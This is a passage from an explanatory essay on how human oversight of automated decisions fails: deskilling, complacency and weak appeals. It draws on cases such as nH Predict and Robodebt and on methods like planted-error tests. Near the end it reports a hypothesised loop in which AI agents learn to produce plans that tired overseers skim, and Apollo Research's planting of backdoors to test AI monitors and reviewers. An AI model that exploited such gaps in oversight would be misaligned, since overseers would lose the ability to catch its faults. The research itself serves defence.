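The fourth case rests on allegations. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lawsuit is about nH Predict, software that forecasts how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The families allege that the insurer used these forecasts to stop paying for the care of Medicare Advantage patients whose doctors thought they still needed it. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

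The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast and later tightened the target to 1%. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could not have added even a day. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could have extended one patient's stay by shortening another's.

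Suppose the allegation is true, and a care coordinator reads that a patient still can't get out of bed alone. She concludes that he needs another week, but ends the payment on the forecast date because she would otherwise miss her target. She follows the software because her employer told her to, which is deference by instruction. She isn't complacent, because she checked the record, and she doesn't show automation bias, because she reached her own conclusion from it.

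Other staff might stop reading the records, since nothing in them could change the outcome. Even this would not be complacency, by the standard that a check should be worth the time it takes. A check prevents a loss only if somebody can act on it, and these employees could not. Skipping it would save time without harming any patient whom the target had not already harmed. The managers who set the target would be at fault. Reminding the coordinator to be vigilant, or teaching her how often the software is wrong, would only make her more aware of errors she had no power to correct.

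The same idea fits parts of the two public cases better than complacency does. Michigan's investigators were applying their agency's method when they averaged wages. Before Australia's online system arrived, officers such as Taylor worked under a manual version of the scheme that used averaging when people did not respond. Taylor was experienced and attentive, but her objections did not change the process.

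The allegations in the nH Predict case suggest that staff were not complacent, though some may have followed a forecast without reading the patient's records when they were free to depart from the forecast. Nobody has tested whether the staff can still estimate a patient's needs without a forecast, so it is unknown whether they have been deskilled.

The plaintiffs allege a loss of contestability. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The plaintiffs treat the first figure as the software's error rate, although appealed denials are not a representative sample. The low appeal rate is more relevant to contestability, because someone recovering from a serious injury may be unable to appeal, or to pay for care while waiting. The plaintiffs also allege that patients who won an appeal could receive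 a new denial soon afterwards. If so, patients could run out of money or time even after winning several appeals.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides state law in this area. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, so the case moved on to the exchange of evidence. He did not rule on whether staff had received the alleged instructions or whether the forecasts had caused any denial.

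### Are they all one failure?

A sceptic could say that the three failures are aspects of a single one, the loss of human control, because in each case software did something harmful and no person stopped it. The solution would then be to put people back in charge. AIhub takes a similar view of Robodebt, arguing that "automating the human out" effectively denies people both an understanding of a decision and a way to respond to it.

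If the three failures were a single failure, repairing one part should repair the rest. Three of the four organisations put people back, which provides a rough test of this.

After the crash, Uber returned to two operators in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Both changes address complacency, but they would not preserve an operator's driving skill or help a pedestrian dispute the car's decisions. Better driving skill would not have helped much in Tempe, because the operator was looking at her phone. The emergency braking that Uber had disabled was another remedy, and it required no extra human control. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

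In early 2017 the Australian government added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The debts remained unlawful. Over the next three financial years, averaging still contributed to between about 52% and 66% of them, and people still had to disprove them. Better letters and a telephone number would have made the debts easier to dispute, but not given an officer the authority to refuse to raise one. The Commission addressed these issues separately. It recommended a clear path to review and a chance to challenge a debt before collection begins, as well as better ways for frontline staff to report problems, which Taylor had lacked.

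Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and gave them all to trained staff. It confirmed this in a legal settlement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Yet Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the agency was still taking nearly $300 every two weeks from the benefits of a woman it had cleared of fraud. A lawyer said he heard every day from people with problems like those of years before. One lawyer's calls can't show how common the problems were, but they show that human review had not given everyone a working way to correct a mistake.

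In the nH Predict case, dropping the alleged target would free staff to use their judgement, but a patient they wrongly refused would still need an appeal that worked in time. Faster appeals alone would help the patients who used them, but staff would still follow the forecasts.

Good human review can partly make up for a loss of contestability, because preventing an error removes the need to contest it. A capable officer with enough time and the authority to say no would have stopped many Robodebt debts before anyone received a letter. But she would have missed some errors, and the people affected by those would have been no better off.

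"Loss of human control" is also a poor description of what happened. In Australia, ministers and senior officials designed the scheme, defended it in public and kept it going for nearly three years after its faults had become obvious. The government stopped relying on averaging alone by announcing that it would. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, managers controlled their staff's decisions to within a few hours of a patient's care. People had plenty of control in both cases, but those who had it did not know the individual's circumstances, and the affected person had almost none.

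The cases do share a likely cause in the pressure to do more with fewer people. Uber wanted to run more cars, and Robodebt's savings depended on having officers do less work. One decision made under this pressure can cause several failures, but each may still need its own fix.

### The eight combinations

Each failure can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and those that include deskilling have the fewest documented cases. Accident investigators and public inquiries seldom test how well people work without a system, while researchers who do test this seldom ask whether anyone could appeal. The shortage of examples may therefore reflect what people have measured more than what has happened. The colonoscopy study from Poland is only a possible example of deskilling, because its doctors may have been making less effort or seeing different patients. The physician trials could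 have provided examples of complacency, as Tempe does, if researchers had recorded whether the doctors checked the advice they followed.

| Deskilling | Complacency | Loss of contestability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Hypothetical: benefits officers can decide claims without software, catch planted errors and quickly reverse wrong refusals |
| Yes | No | No | Possibly the Polish colonoscopy study: with the software off, the doctors had no output to check, and the patients had no decision to dispute |
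| No | Yes | No | The Tempe crash |
| No | No | Yes | Robodebt's first online phase, if officers kept their skills; also the nH Predict case, if the allegations are true and staff kept theirs |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hypothetical: operators at a chemical plant can no longer run it by hand and rarely look at the gauges, but nobody is making decisions about individuals |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hypothetical: officers open every form but no longer know how to weigh medical evidence, and appeals go back to the same software |
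| No | Yes | Yes | Possibly the MiDAS cases that investigators handled, if some of them failed to check and the agency kept its skills |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical: officers can't decide a claim alone, sign recommendations unread and send every complaint back to the software; MiDAS would belong here if the staff cuts also cost the agency its skills |

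## How does one failure bring on another?

Each failure can occur alone, but within one organisation the three may also reinforce each other. Suppose the benefits officers stop opening the forms. After a few years they no longer know how to weigh a specialist's letter, so they learn less from a form when they do open it. The office sends appeals to the same officers, who can't see what is wrong with the refusals and uphold them. Hardly any claimants win, so the managers conclude that the software is almost perfect and allow even less time per claim.

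This story is plausible, but its steps have very different kinds of support.

| Link | How it would work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Too little checking causes deskilling | People who stop checking lose practice | A case study, models and some indirect measurements |
| Better software causes deskilling | Managers decide that the skill is no longer worth its cost | Modelled |
| Deskilling causes missed errors and deference | People can't tell when the system is wrong | Partly measured, by comparing people with different experience |
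| Deskilling and deference cause loss of contestability | Reviewers confirm whatever the system decided | Argued, with examples |
| Loss of contestability causes too little checking | Nobody reports the errors, so trust stays too high | Argued, with examples |
| Loss of contestability causes deskilling | The organisation bears less of the harm, so it spends less on skill | Argued by extension from a model |

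### An accounting firm that forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its services was tracking how clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, lose value. The country's accounting and tax rules treat this depreciation differently, so accountants must record the difference. If it builds up for years, its source becomes hard to trace. There is little official guidance, and people learn the work mainly by doing it.

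In 2008 the firm began using specialised software. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation and produced reports for accounting, tax and audit. The tax report resembled the official form and included answers to questions the tax office might ask. Rinta-Kahila explains in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It almost never made a mistake, and its vendor updated it whenever the law changed.

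As a precaution, the firm made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others, but it never tested what they knew. The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already took care of everything. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

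In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the colleague who had kept up the expertise soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had recorded them automatically and at least one accountant had not known that it needed doing. The firm had to bring in the software's vendor to trace and correct the errors. It then made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 its accountants were clearly recovering the skill.

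Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops:

- Mindfulness loop: people do a burdensome task attentively, become better at it and find it less of a burden.
- Reliance loop: people hand the task to software, which reduces the burden at once.
- Individual skill-erosion loop: reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task would now be harder for them, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.
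- Organisational skill-erosion loop: the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and staff lose skill faster.

The evidence for these loops comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers arrived after the firm had dropped the software, so they relied on people's memories. Professional accountants later found the diagram of the loops relevant to their work, but their opinion doesn't test whether the loops caused the loss of skill. The errors are better evidence than the memories, because the firm did produce wrong figures and need outside help to correct them. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the subject as deeply as an older colleague, so part of the problem was that some staff never acquired the skill.

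It is less clear that the accountants were complacent. If the software was as reliable as they said, checking its reports would have caught almost nothing and so seemed a waste of time. But checking also gives people practice, which the formula p × q × L leaves out. Suppose a check costs £10 and preserves skill worth £3 as insurance against losing the software. The check is worthwhile if it prevents more than £7 of losses on average. If the practice was valuable enough, the accountants could have been checking too little even though there was almost nothing to find.

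*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measures lost skill more directly, in an experiment on news. It reports that AI help improved people's judgements while they had it, but that they became worse at detecting fake content on their own. Their ability to recognise real content held steady. The paper interprets this as a failure to absorb the methods of detection behind the AI's answers. However, the experiment tested AI help as a whole, so it can't show that too little checking caused the decline. To isolate that link, researchers could give everyone the same system, require a random half to check its output, and later test both halves without it.

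### Two possible outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to study how reliance and skill affect each other over time. In the model, a person has a skill level between 0 and 1 and delegates some share of her tasks to an AI. Her skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them. She delegates more when the AI outperforms her and less when she outperforms the AI.

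If a rule fixed the share of tasks she delegated, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. At the decay rate in the paper's main examples, delegating a third of her tasks would lead to a skill of 0.5. When she adjusts the share herself, she can end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

A small difference in how much a person delegates at the start can decide whether she gains or loses skill. Suppose she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. If she begins by delegating slightly less than a third of her tasks, she improves, overtakes the AI and delegates less and less. If she begins slightly above a third, she gets worse, falls behind the AI and eventually delegates everything.

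A better AI makes a person more likely to lose her skill. Someone with a skill of 0.8 whose AI has a skill of 0.5 will keep hers if she starts by delegating less than a third. If the AI is as skilled as she is, that limit falls to a ninth.

The extreme outcomes depend partly on the assumptions that delegated tasks teach a person nothing and that unused skill fades to zero. Huang and Vishnoi report the same two-way split in versions where people learn from the AI. But they haven't fitted the model to real people and intend it only as a qualitative guide. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a similar "delegation feedback loop" and acknowledges that no long-term study has tested the loop as a whole.

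The person in this model considers only how well she and the AI are performing now, not how her choice will affect her skill next year. If short-sightedness were the only problem, a warning might solve it.

### Choosing to let skill fade

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose managers do look ahead. Its staff and an automated checker look for errors, and the checker sometimes stops working. Each period, the managers decide how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that unused skills fade.

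The model starts from the sensitivity index, d′, which measures how well someone separates errors from correct cases. Its square is the sum of three kinds of evidence:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people can detect without specialist training. The checker adds 2.25 in its weakest version, 16 in its best version and nothing during an outage. The false-alarm rate is always 5%.

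Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. According to the model's formula, adding one unit of human skill to the baseline raises detection from about 13% to 30% during an outage and from 47% to 59% while the weakest checker is working. While the best checker is working, it raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.4%, because that checker leaves people almost nothing to catch. A better checker therefore makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, although the same skill would be just as useful in an outage.

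Managers weigh the value of practice against its cost, which is high because staff have to do by hand what the software would do faster. As the checker improves, managers cut practice, and skill declines until the little practice that remains is just enough to maintain it.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected at the start of an outage | Errors detected ten periods later |
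|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are simulated values for three organisations that differ only in their checkers. In the model, an organisation that replaced the weakest checker with the best would end up in the bottom row once its staff's old skill had faded.

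During an outage, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks to about six points within ten periods, because retraining starts immediately and helps from the next period on. Real training may take longer. In a separate example, skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help. An organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout the wait must start the outage with about 1.37, unless people already in training are due to finish in time.

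The managers foresee this loss of skill and bear the full harm from missed errors, but they accept the loss because doing so leaves them better off overall. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, although during outages the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Deskilling can therefore result from an informed choice, without any complacency.

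The choice may still be unacceptable, because the average doesn't show who is harmed. If a claimant's case contains an error and comes up just as an outage starts, staff with the best checker have a 78.5% chance of missing it, and the better protection other claimants had last year doesn't help her.

The model's result holds only if human skill adds information even while the checker is working. If people were needed only during outages, as in a different model by Singh and colleagues, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Human skill and the checker must also be substitutes, as they always are in the first model when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Some real tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, which could give managers a reason to maintain more skill.

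Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that errors are equally common whether or not it is working. But a software update might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, in which case managers who assumed equal rates would maintain too little skill among their staff. The model also leaves out automation bias, so its staff make full use of the checker's evidence without deferring to it too much. The size of the effect depends on illustrative values, such as a 15% loss of skill per period. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the colonoscopy and aviation studies they cite don't isolate this mechanism.

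### When people can no longer see the error

An officer who has forgotten how to interpret neurological reports may read every page of one and still miss the software's mistake. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists did better than beginners, which gives some indication of how much skill helps people catch such mistakes. But the experiment compared different people, not the same people before and after they had lost skill.

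Losing skill also makes checking less worthwhile. Once the officer can spot very few errors, checking may not be worth the effort. If so, he is no longer being complacent when he signs without looking, though complacency may have caused him to lose the skill.

The officer also has good reason to defer more, since the software is now more likely to be right than he is. This is dangerous because he can't recognise the cases where it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, without measuring the effect, that people who lose skill and motivation through dependence on AI may become less able to judge how far to trust it, which would deepen their dependence. Skill doesn't guarantee careful checking, since Mosier and colleagues found more omission errors among experienced pilots than among inexperienced ones. Restoring the officer's skill would make his checks more useful, but it wouldn't ensure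 that he made them.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of decline affects people who supervise AI agents, and they summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to understand the task, follow a long series of steps and recognise when to intervene. In their account, because the agent does the work, she has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare interpretations and question her assumptions. Her skills fade, and she relies more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. She is then poorly prepared when a rare failure occurs.

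The paper also describes a feedback loop that changes the agent itself. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers tend to approve plans that are easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more such plans, which overseers would scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential problem and do not test it.

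Their evidence for the decline in skill is mostly indirect. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but those doctors performed the examinations themselves, and it is uncertain whether the software made them worse. They also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show how well those people could later catch an error. A review by Zhai and colleagues covers research on students who rely on AI for their own work, rather than people who supervise an agent.

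The most relevant evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising software agents. The developers said they found it hard to review code that agents had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it in progress. The interviews can't establish whether the developers used to be better at finding faults. The personal accounts that Mitchell and colleagues cite, which include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, can't establish this either.

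None of this evidence compares how well the same people caught errors before and after a period of overseeing agents. It gives some support to the narrower claim that people who let AI do a task can lose, or never acquire, the skills needed for oversight. It does not show that overseeing is itself harmful. Careful oversight might preserve skill, since a developer who reads an agent's code closely is still practising. A better test would assign some developers to write code, others to review an agent's code closely and others to accept it with little review, then ask all of them to find faults without help.

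Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect oversight to be difficult, but the difficulty won't necessarily make people worse at it.

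### How weak appeals keep errors hidden

Citron argues that hearing officers tend to side with the computer, and this argument is stronger if they have lost the skill to judge a claim without it. In the earlier example of a five-step challenge, 33% of people got relief in time. That share would fall to 8% if the reviewers lost so much skill that only 20% of the people who reached them succeeded, instead of 80%.

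This link is weaker when the claimant can supply the missing evidence herself. A reviewer needs no medical knowledge to spot a mismatch between 20 metres on a form and 200 in the file, but does need it to settle a dispute about what a neurological report implies. Michigan's reviewers reversed many fraud findings by applying a simple rule about wage records, so an office can correct some errors even if its staff have lost much of their expertise.

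A reviewer may also pass the question back to the system. When the tax agency queried the accounting firm's reports, one accountant answered by copying and pasting the software's suggested text. The agency was asking for an explanation from someone responsible for the report, and it got more output from the software. No harm seems to have followed, because the reports were right. The agency's query wasn't an appeal against a decision, but in the benefits office, a reviewer with the same habit would answer an appeal by repeating the system's refusal.

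If few people succeed in challenging errors, the organisation may also underestimate how many errors it makes. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 claims, and managers learn of an error only when a claimant wins an appeal. If 20 claimants win, the error rate appears to be 0.2%, and it would appear even lower if appeals were harder. Because 0.2% is below the 0.25% at which checking breaks even in the earlier example, the managers conclude that officers needn't open the forms. The true rate is 1%, at which each check would save £40 on average.

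A lack of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. The accounting firm received few questions from the tax agency while it used the software, and in that case the reports were accurate. After the firm dropped the software, outside questions exposed a loss of skill that its managers had not noticed. Successful challenges can also expose unnoticed problems, but only if somebody acts on the pattern. In the Robodebt scheme, the department corrected individual debts after tribunal decisions but otherwise carried on as before.

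Weak appeals could cause deskilling directly, by reducing the organisation's incentive to maintain skill. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the middle checker keeps a skill level of 2.46 if it bears all the harm from missed errors, and its staff detect 50% of errors at the start of an outage. If it bears only 30% of the harm, its skill level is 0.57 and its staff detect 23%. Gan and Gan suggest using accountability and liability to make the organisation bear more of the harm. Successful appeals might do this too, since an office that loses one has to pay the claimant and redo the work. If claimants can't appeal effectively, the office saves money by letting its officers' skill fade, and the claimants bear most of the harm when the software fails.

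## How can an organisation tell which failure it has?

Suppose the benefits office adds a second program that scores each recommendation for how likely it is to be wrong. Officers use the score to help decide which recommendations to reject. Managers test two teams on old claims with settled answers, including some claims with wrong recommendations. Team A catches 80% of the errors and Team B catches 84%. Team A is hardly using the skills it has, and Team B has lost most of the skill it had three years ago, but the managers might miss both problems because both teams caught most of the errors.

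The managers can't tell from the assisted scores which failure the organisation has, because a good checker can hide either problem. They also need to test each team without the checker and the checker without a team, and to have a way to compare the results.

### How d′ works

An officer scores a hit when he rejects a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm when he rejects a correct one. The sensitivity index combines the two rates:

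d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. An officer who decides each file by coin toss catches half of the errors but rejects half of the correct recommendations, so his d′ is 0. An officer who catches half of the errors and rejects only 5% of the correct recommendations has a d′ of 1.645.

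Gan and Gan add squared d′ values in their model of checker outages, and the same rule predicts what people and a system should achieve together. It holds if their evidence is independent and the people make full use of it:

d′² together = d′² of the people alone + d′² of the system alone

Say that the checker's own squared d′ is 6.25 and that everyone has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Team A | Team B |
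|---|---|---|
| Errors caught without the checker | 50% | 21% |
| Squared d′ without the checker | 2.71 | 0.70 |
| Predicted squared d′ with the checker | 8.96 | 6.95 |
| Predicted share of errors caught with the checker | 91% | 84% |
| Actual share of errors caught with the checker | 80% | 84% |

Team B does as well with the checker as its remaining skill allows. Its weakness appears only when the checker is off. The managers can call this deskilling because the same officers caught 50% of errors unaided in a test three years ago.

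Team A should catch 91% of errors with the checker but catches only 80%. The checker alone would also catch 80% at the same false-alarm rate, so the officers are not improving on it. They would get the same score if they copied its answer every time.

### Other reasons for a shortfall

People can also fall short of the prediction by trusting a system too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked 113 people to judge whether images made of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid improved their scores in all three experiments, but they still scored about one unit of d′ below the additive prediction. They were right about 90% of the time with the aid, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers.

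These people moved towards the aid's answer, but less than its accuracy justified, so they weren't complacent. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but people seem to have made little use of this. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people, who fell furthest below the best possible score when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They had failed to rely on the aid more when they should have.

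A manager can tell the two problems apart by looking at the mistakes officers make. Those who rely too much on the checker let through errors it scored low, while those who rely on it too little dismiss its correct warnings. Officers can also follow the checker about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to distinguish between cases.

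Overlapping evidence is harder to rule out. If the officers and the checker both draw mainly on the same specialist's letter, their evidence isn't independent and 91% was never achievable. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the shortfall measures overlap and deference together, but the unaided tests give a clue. Team A alone misses 50% of the errors and the checker alone misses 20%, so if their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 10% or so. If both miss the same 19%, the officers miss nearly everything that the checker misses, and more diligence would not have got them to 91%.

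The additive rule assumes that the system gives a graded score, but many systems only raise a flag or stay silent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates the best that a person can do with such a flag. Someone with a d′ of 1 using an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach at most about 2.06, whereas the additive rule gives 2.24. A manager who applied the rule to a yes-or-no flag would blame staff for a shortfall caused by the flag's lack of detail.

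Experts may also appear to ignore an aid when they have less to gain from it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved detection among novices but made no significant difference to certified airport screeners. The novices' d′ averaged 1.32 and the screeners' 2.31. From those levels, an aid with a squared d′ of 1 should raise a novice's d′ by 0.34 and a screener's by only 0.21, and a small experiment could easily miss the screener's gain.

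Small tests are a problem for the benefits office as well. Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 for a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases. Team A's shortfall is about 0.5, and the prediction it is measured against depends on two other tests with their own standard errors, so a single round of testing might well not establish the shortfall. The difference between the two teams' unaided scores is about 0.8, which is easier to detect. Adding correct cases to the test helps most, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms, too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. With 400 correct cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

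### Planting errors in daily work

Officers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. To find out how they check on an ordinary day, managers have to plant errors among real files and stop any planted refusal before the letter goes out.

The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because obvious ones test only whether an officer looked, while subtle ones also test skill. If managers also test officers on the same kinds of subtle error with the system off, they can compare the results to narrow down the cause.

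| Obvious errors in daily work | Subtle errors in daily work | Subtle errors with the system off | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Caught | The officer is not looking |
| Caught | Missed | Caught | The officer looks, but too briefly, or defers to the system |
| Caught | Missed | Missed | The officer lacks the skill |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | The officer is not looking and lacks the skill |

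Each entry has to rest on many files, since anyone can miss one error. The officer may also have had no fair chance to catch it. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for effective oversight that depend mostly on the employer, including access to the relevant information and the authority to intervene. An officer who spots an error but isn't allowed to overrule the software will fail the test however skilled and careful he is, so managers should ask what he noticed as well as count what he rejected.

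For years, the US Transportation Security Administration has planted pictures of guns and explosives in X-ray images of real passengers' bags. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, described how airport managers must review the results every month and send officers who fall below a target for retraining. The agency also tests officers on X-ray images once a year, away from the checkpoint. Comparing the two scores could help show whether an officer lacks skill or is failing to check carefully. An officer who passes the annual test but keeps missing planted guns at work can recognise a gun and is probably not looking properly.

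The results were too incomplete for much analysis of this kind. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from planted images in fiscal year 2013. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, and the TSA had switched off the planted images on those machines for an extended period. The TSA also had no process for checking that every airport had submitted its data.

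Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% of them contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images with the threat in a bag. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats, but some may have learned to spot flawed images. In the benefits office, a planted error might stand out because the file has an odd reference number.

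Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures, because people miss rare things more often than common ones and planting makes errors less rare. An office in which 1% of recommendations are wrong could limit this effect by planting one error in every 200 files, which would raise the rate to only about 1.5%. But an officer who handles 40 files a day would meet just one planted error a week, or about 50 a year. That is too few to judge one officer precisely, so the office would have to pool results across officers.

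Some AI companies face the same question about their own staff. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but according to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, reviewers read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. Planting flaws among those 50 would test only the reviewers, while planting them across all the AI agents' work would also show how many flaws never reach a reviewer.

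Asking staff how well they check doesn't work, though it is much easier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed them.

Counting how often staff overrule the system is also ambiguous, since a low number could mean that the system is good or that staff aren't checking its decisions. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override of an AI decision and the reasons for it. As an option, it suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. Unlike the log, this test can show whether a reviewer who rarely overrides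 the system would do so when necessary.

### Repeating the tests with the system off

To find out whether officers are losing skill, the office has to repeat the unaided test on the same people, using new cases of similar difficulty. Gan and Gan add that the test should include the kinds of cases staff would face in a real outage. A checker may fail because the work has changed, for instance when a new benefit brings in forms it can't read. Officers would then have to decide unfamiliar claims without help, and a test on familiar claims would overstate how well they would do.

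A change in how a test is run can look like a change in skill. The share of TSA officers who passed their annual tests at the first attempt dipped in 2010. TSA officials attributed the dip to the agency's own staff taking over the scoring from a contractor and being less flexible. The pass rate rose again in 2015, when the agency introduced practice runs. The pass rate could have moved both times without any change in how well officers could spot a weapon.

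Managers also need a record of how much unaided work people do between tests, or they won't know why a score fell. In 2013, the aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan recount that three years later, government auditors found the regulator poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Even a good record can't show whether the system caused the decline, because staff may have left or claims may have become harder. An office that is still introducing its system can find out by choosing at random which teams get it first. Gan and Gan propose such a study, in which every team eventually receives the system and researchers test unaided performance throughout. If skill falls faster in the teams that have had the system longer, the system is probably the cause. Most offices will have missed this opportunity because they gave everyone the system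 at once and never measured skill beforehand.

### Testing the system by itself

The additive rule also needs the system's own d′, which can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a redesigned form makes the checker less able to detect errors, and its squared d′ falls from 6.25 to 2.25. Team A's officers still catch 50% of errors unaided, but now start to use the checker perfectly. With the weakened checker, they can catch at most 72%. If the managers assume that the checker is as good as ever, they will expect 91% and wrongly blame the shortfall on complacency.

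To avoid this, the office can run the checker by itself on fresh cases from current work and score its answers the same way as the officers'. An old test set would not be enough because it contains none of the redesigned forms, nor would checking that the program is switched on and responding. *GAO Report Highlights Concerns over TSA Screening Technologies* (Security Magazine, 2019) reports that the TSA certified its screening machines before sending them to airports, and that screeners regularly calibrated them to show that they were minimally operational. But the agency did not make sure that the machines still met its detection requirements once in use, although their performance could degrade over time.

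### Errors that nobody appealed

None of these tests shows whether a wrongly refused claimant can get the refusal reversed. Most organisations would look at their appeals, but these leave out everyone who didn't appeal. Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 1,000 people appeal and 800 of them win. As with Medicare Advantage, the 80% success rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,000 refusals were wrong.

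The office can find out by re-examining a random sample of those 9,000. If 5% of the sample turn out to be wrong, that implies about 450 wrong refusals among the 9,000. Adding the 800 that claimants got reversed gives about 1,250 errors, of which appeals corrected 64%. If the re-check found 20% wrong instead, there would be about 1,800 uncorrected errors, and appeals would have corrected only 31%, even though the number of appeals and their success rate were the same.

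This calculation treats the results of the 1,000 appeals as correct. The office should also re-check some of the 800 appeals that succeeded and some of the 200 that failed, in case the reviewers merely confirm the software's decisions. The people re-checking them must be independent of the original decision and must not rely on the same software, or they will repeat its mistakes.

American unemployment insurance has a permanent system of this kind. According to the US Department of Labor, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent investigators audit them. The audits of paid claims can also catch wrong payments, which appeals don't correct. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the American workers' rights group NELP, explains that states must take part and uses the audit results to look for wrongful denials.

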